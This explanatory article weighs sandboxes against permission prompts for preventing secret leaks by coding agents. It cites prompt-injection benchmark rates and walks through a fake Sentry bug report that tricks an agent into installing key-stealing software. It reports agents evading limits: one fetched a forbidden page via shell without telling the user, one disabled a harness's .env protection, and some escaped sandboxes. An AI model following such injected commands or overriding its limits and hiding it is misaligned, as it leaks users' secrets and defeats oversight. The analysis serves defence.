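Approving a host for the rest of the session also moves later attempts to use it from the blocked group to the allowed group. Each percentage point that moves adds 0.9 points to the leaks with approvals kept and a full point with auto-allow. When half of the blocked attempts have moved, leaks total 63% with approvals kept and 67% with auto-allow. This is a practical reason for NVIDIA's advice against letting one approval cover many later uses of a connection.

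An attacker can also choose the route, and will send the secret to an allowed host where anyone can open an account. This moves the result towards the second row of the table. A leak that a model causes by mistake isn't deliberately routed around the sandbox, so the sandbox should remain more effective against accidents.

Users can prevent some of this by having the sandbox refuse new hosts without asking. A proxy can also check more than the host. In the cloud version of Claude Code, Anthropic sends all Git traffic through a proxy that checks the repository and the branch (the agent's line of changes) before adding the developer's real credential. This wouldn't stop the agent from committing a key to its own branch, but it would stop an attacker from redirecting the commit to another repository.

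### Do fewer prompts make people more careful?

Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. A developer who used to see 100 prompts a day would then see 16, and could spend about six times as long on each without losing time overall.

The 84% reduction was in interruptions, and the announcement doesn't report how many leaks occurred before or after. It also doesn't cover sandboxes used with the usual approvals. The reduction came from letting commands run without a prompt, so a user who keeps those approvals shouldn't expect it, and may even see more prompts because the sandbox adds its own about hosts.

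The hope is that people will read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. Anthropic and NVIDIA both warn that people pay less attention as prompts multiply, but neither shows that attention recovers when the number falls. Someone who has clicked "yes" for months might keep doing so.

Yan's experiment comes closer to testing this. People who received prompts only for flagged actions approved 46% of the excessive ones, compared with about 40% for people who saw every action, so fewer prompts didn't make them more careful. However, a simulated day of 18 actions may be too short to tire anyone, and the participants weren't developers. Fewer prompts might still help someone who normally sees 100 a day.

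A better argument for fewer prompts is that leaks may make up a larger share of those that remain. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts would expose a secret. An 84% reduction leaves 160 prompts. If one of the 10 leaks now goes to an allowed host without a prompt, nine are left, and the share of harmful prompts rises from 1% to almost 6%. A developer who finds a problem in one of every 18 prompts has more reason to keep reading them than one who finds a problem in one of every 100.

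In the main example, a small gain in the supervisor's attention would make up for the check that auto-allow removes. If the supervisor catches 13.3% of the remaining attempts instead of 10%, auto-allow does as well as keeping all the approvals. A supervisor who already catches 50% would have to reach about 67%, which is a lot to expect from shorter queues alone.

### How often does an injection succeed?

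A sandbox can stop a leak only when an agent attempts one, so its value also depends on how often agents do. For prompt injection, published rates range from a fraction of 1% to 85%.

The low figures come from benchmarks, including the Gray Swan benchmark, on which Claude Opus 4.7 had rates of 0.1% on one attempt and 5 to 6% after 100. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the report released with the model in July 2026, said the company had retired that benchmark because Claude models scored too well for it to show differences between releases.

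Gray Swan built the replacement with Anthropic, other model developers and the British and American government AI testing institutes. In a competition with 28 scenarios, participants wrote hidden instructions meant to make agents do irreversible harm, including stealing private data. The organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. They measured how likely an attacker was to succeed at least once in a given number of attempts.

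| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the others ran in their public versions, which may have included safeguards. This makes Claude's lead more impressive, although Anthropic is reporting on its own model. The attacks were also a fixed set, and new ones written for Opus 5 might succeed more often.

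Anthropic also tested coding agents with Shade, an attack program from Gray Swan that improves through repeated attempts. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With extended thinking on, Opus 5 followed the injected instruction in 0.56% of attempts, or about 45 out of 8,000, spread over 13 scenarios. When a separate check inspected tool results before the model acted on them, the rate fell to 0.18%, and attacks succeeded in only four scenarios.

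The count of scenarios is more worrying than the percentage, because a persistent attacker broke through at least once in about a third of the situations tested, or a tenth with the extra check. Anthropic calls the test deliberately generous to the attacker, because a real attacker doesn't know the target's setup and risks discovery with every attempt. But Shade was trained against earlier models, not Opus 5, so the test may understate what a program trained against Opus 5 could achieve.

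Results also vary with the task, so a low attack success rate in one kind of work doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. In a browser test of Claude Cowork, professional attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 3.7% of attempts without safeguards, nearly seven times the rate in the coding test. With auto mode on, none succeeded. The earlier Claude Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 in the coding test, but attackers succeeded against it in 29.7% of attempts in the browser test.

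### The Tenet test

The 85% comes from Tenet Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. It would work as follows:

1. An attacker sends Sentry a false error report. Many websites publish the identifier needed to do this, because visitors' browsers use it to report real errors.
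2. The report includes a command, which the attacker formats to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem.
3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix unresolved errors, and the agent retrieves the report through Sentry's MCP server.
4. The agent takes the command for a recommended fix and runs it. This installs the attacker's software, which can collect keys from the environment variables and send them out.

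Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Forkast gives 85% as the rate against Claude Code alone. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't say how many attempts the figure is based on, so it's hard to judge how reliable it is. Tenet says that more than 100 agents acted on its false reports, some of them at real organisations.

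The benchmark rates and Tenet's figure can both be correct. The benchmarks average many attacks over many situations, while Tenet tested one attack designed for one tool. Tenet's instruction also fits the user's request unusually well. A developer who asks for an error to be fixed expects the agent to follow advice about fixing it, so the instruction looks less like an attack. Agents ran the command even when they had been instructed to ignore untrusted data. Installing a package is also less obviously harmful than sending a file to a stranger, and Tenet may have counted the attack as successful once the agent installed the package. Opus 5 came out after the test, so its low scores don't show that Tenet was wrong about the agents it attacked.

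A sandbox could help considerably here. A supervisor might approve the installation because installing packages is a normal way to fix errors, and the package registry may already be on the allowlist. But the installed software would run inside the sandbox. If it tried to send the keys to the attacker's server, the sandbox would block the connection or show a prompt naming the new host. The sandbox wouldn't stop the software from sending the keys through an allowed site.

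The two kinds of figure lead to very different estimates of how many leaks a sandbox prevents. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 hostile texts, and its attempted leaks are spread over the routes as in the main example. If the agent follows 0.2% of the texts, it makes two attempts, and adding a sandbox to the approvals reduces the expected leaks from 1.8 to about 0.7. If it follows 85%, it makes 850 attempts, and the sandbox reduces the expected leaks from 765 to 306. The sandbox prevents 60% of the expected leaks in both cases, which is about one leak in the first case and 459 in the second.

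### When the agent itself tries to get around a limit

Injection benchmarks don't cover leaks that happen without an attacker, which worried the sandbox's defenders most in the January discussion. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Opus 5 gives some idea of how agents behave when a restriction gets in the way of their work. Anthropic found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. An agent can produce hundreds of responses in one session, so a large team might still see such attempts regularly, though most would not involve a secret.

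Two of these cases show the difference between an instruction and a boundary. In one, Anthropic had told Opus 5 not to use shell commands to fetch web pages. When the web-fetching tool couldn't open a site, the model reasoned that the rule didn't really apply, fetched the page with a shell command and didn't tell the user. In the other, an earlier version of the model tried to search the web from inside a sandbox by exploiting a weakness that a previous model had used elsewhere. The request failed because this sandbox didn't have that weakness.

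A developer in the January discussion described a similar problem with the OpenCode harness, which had a rule protecting the project's .env file. When the developer pressed the agent to continue, it replaced the file with a copy it had written elsewhere, then edited the harness's settings to turn the protection off. The agent was only trying to finish its task. An operating-system limit on writing to the settings file would have blocked the settings change.

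Sandboxes have failed in this way too. Anthropic says its models have sometimes escaped one to complete a task. But the successful block involved no attacker and didn't depend on anyone noticing the request, and a supervisor is least likely to help in such cases. A developer who approves calls by hand can add that protection and keep the approvals, but will get some extra prompts about hosts, and some programs won't run inside the sandbox.
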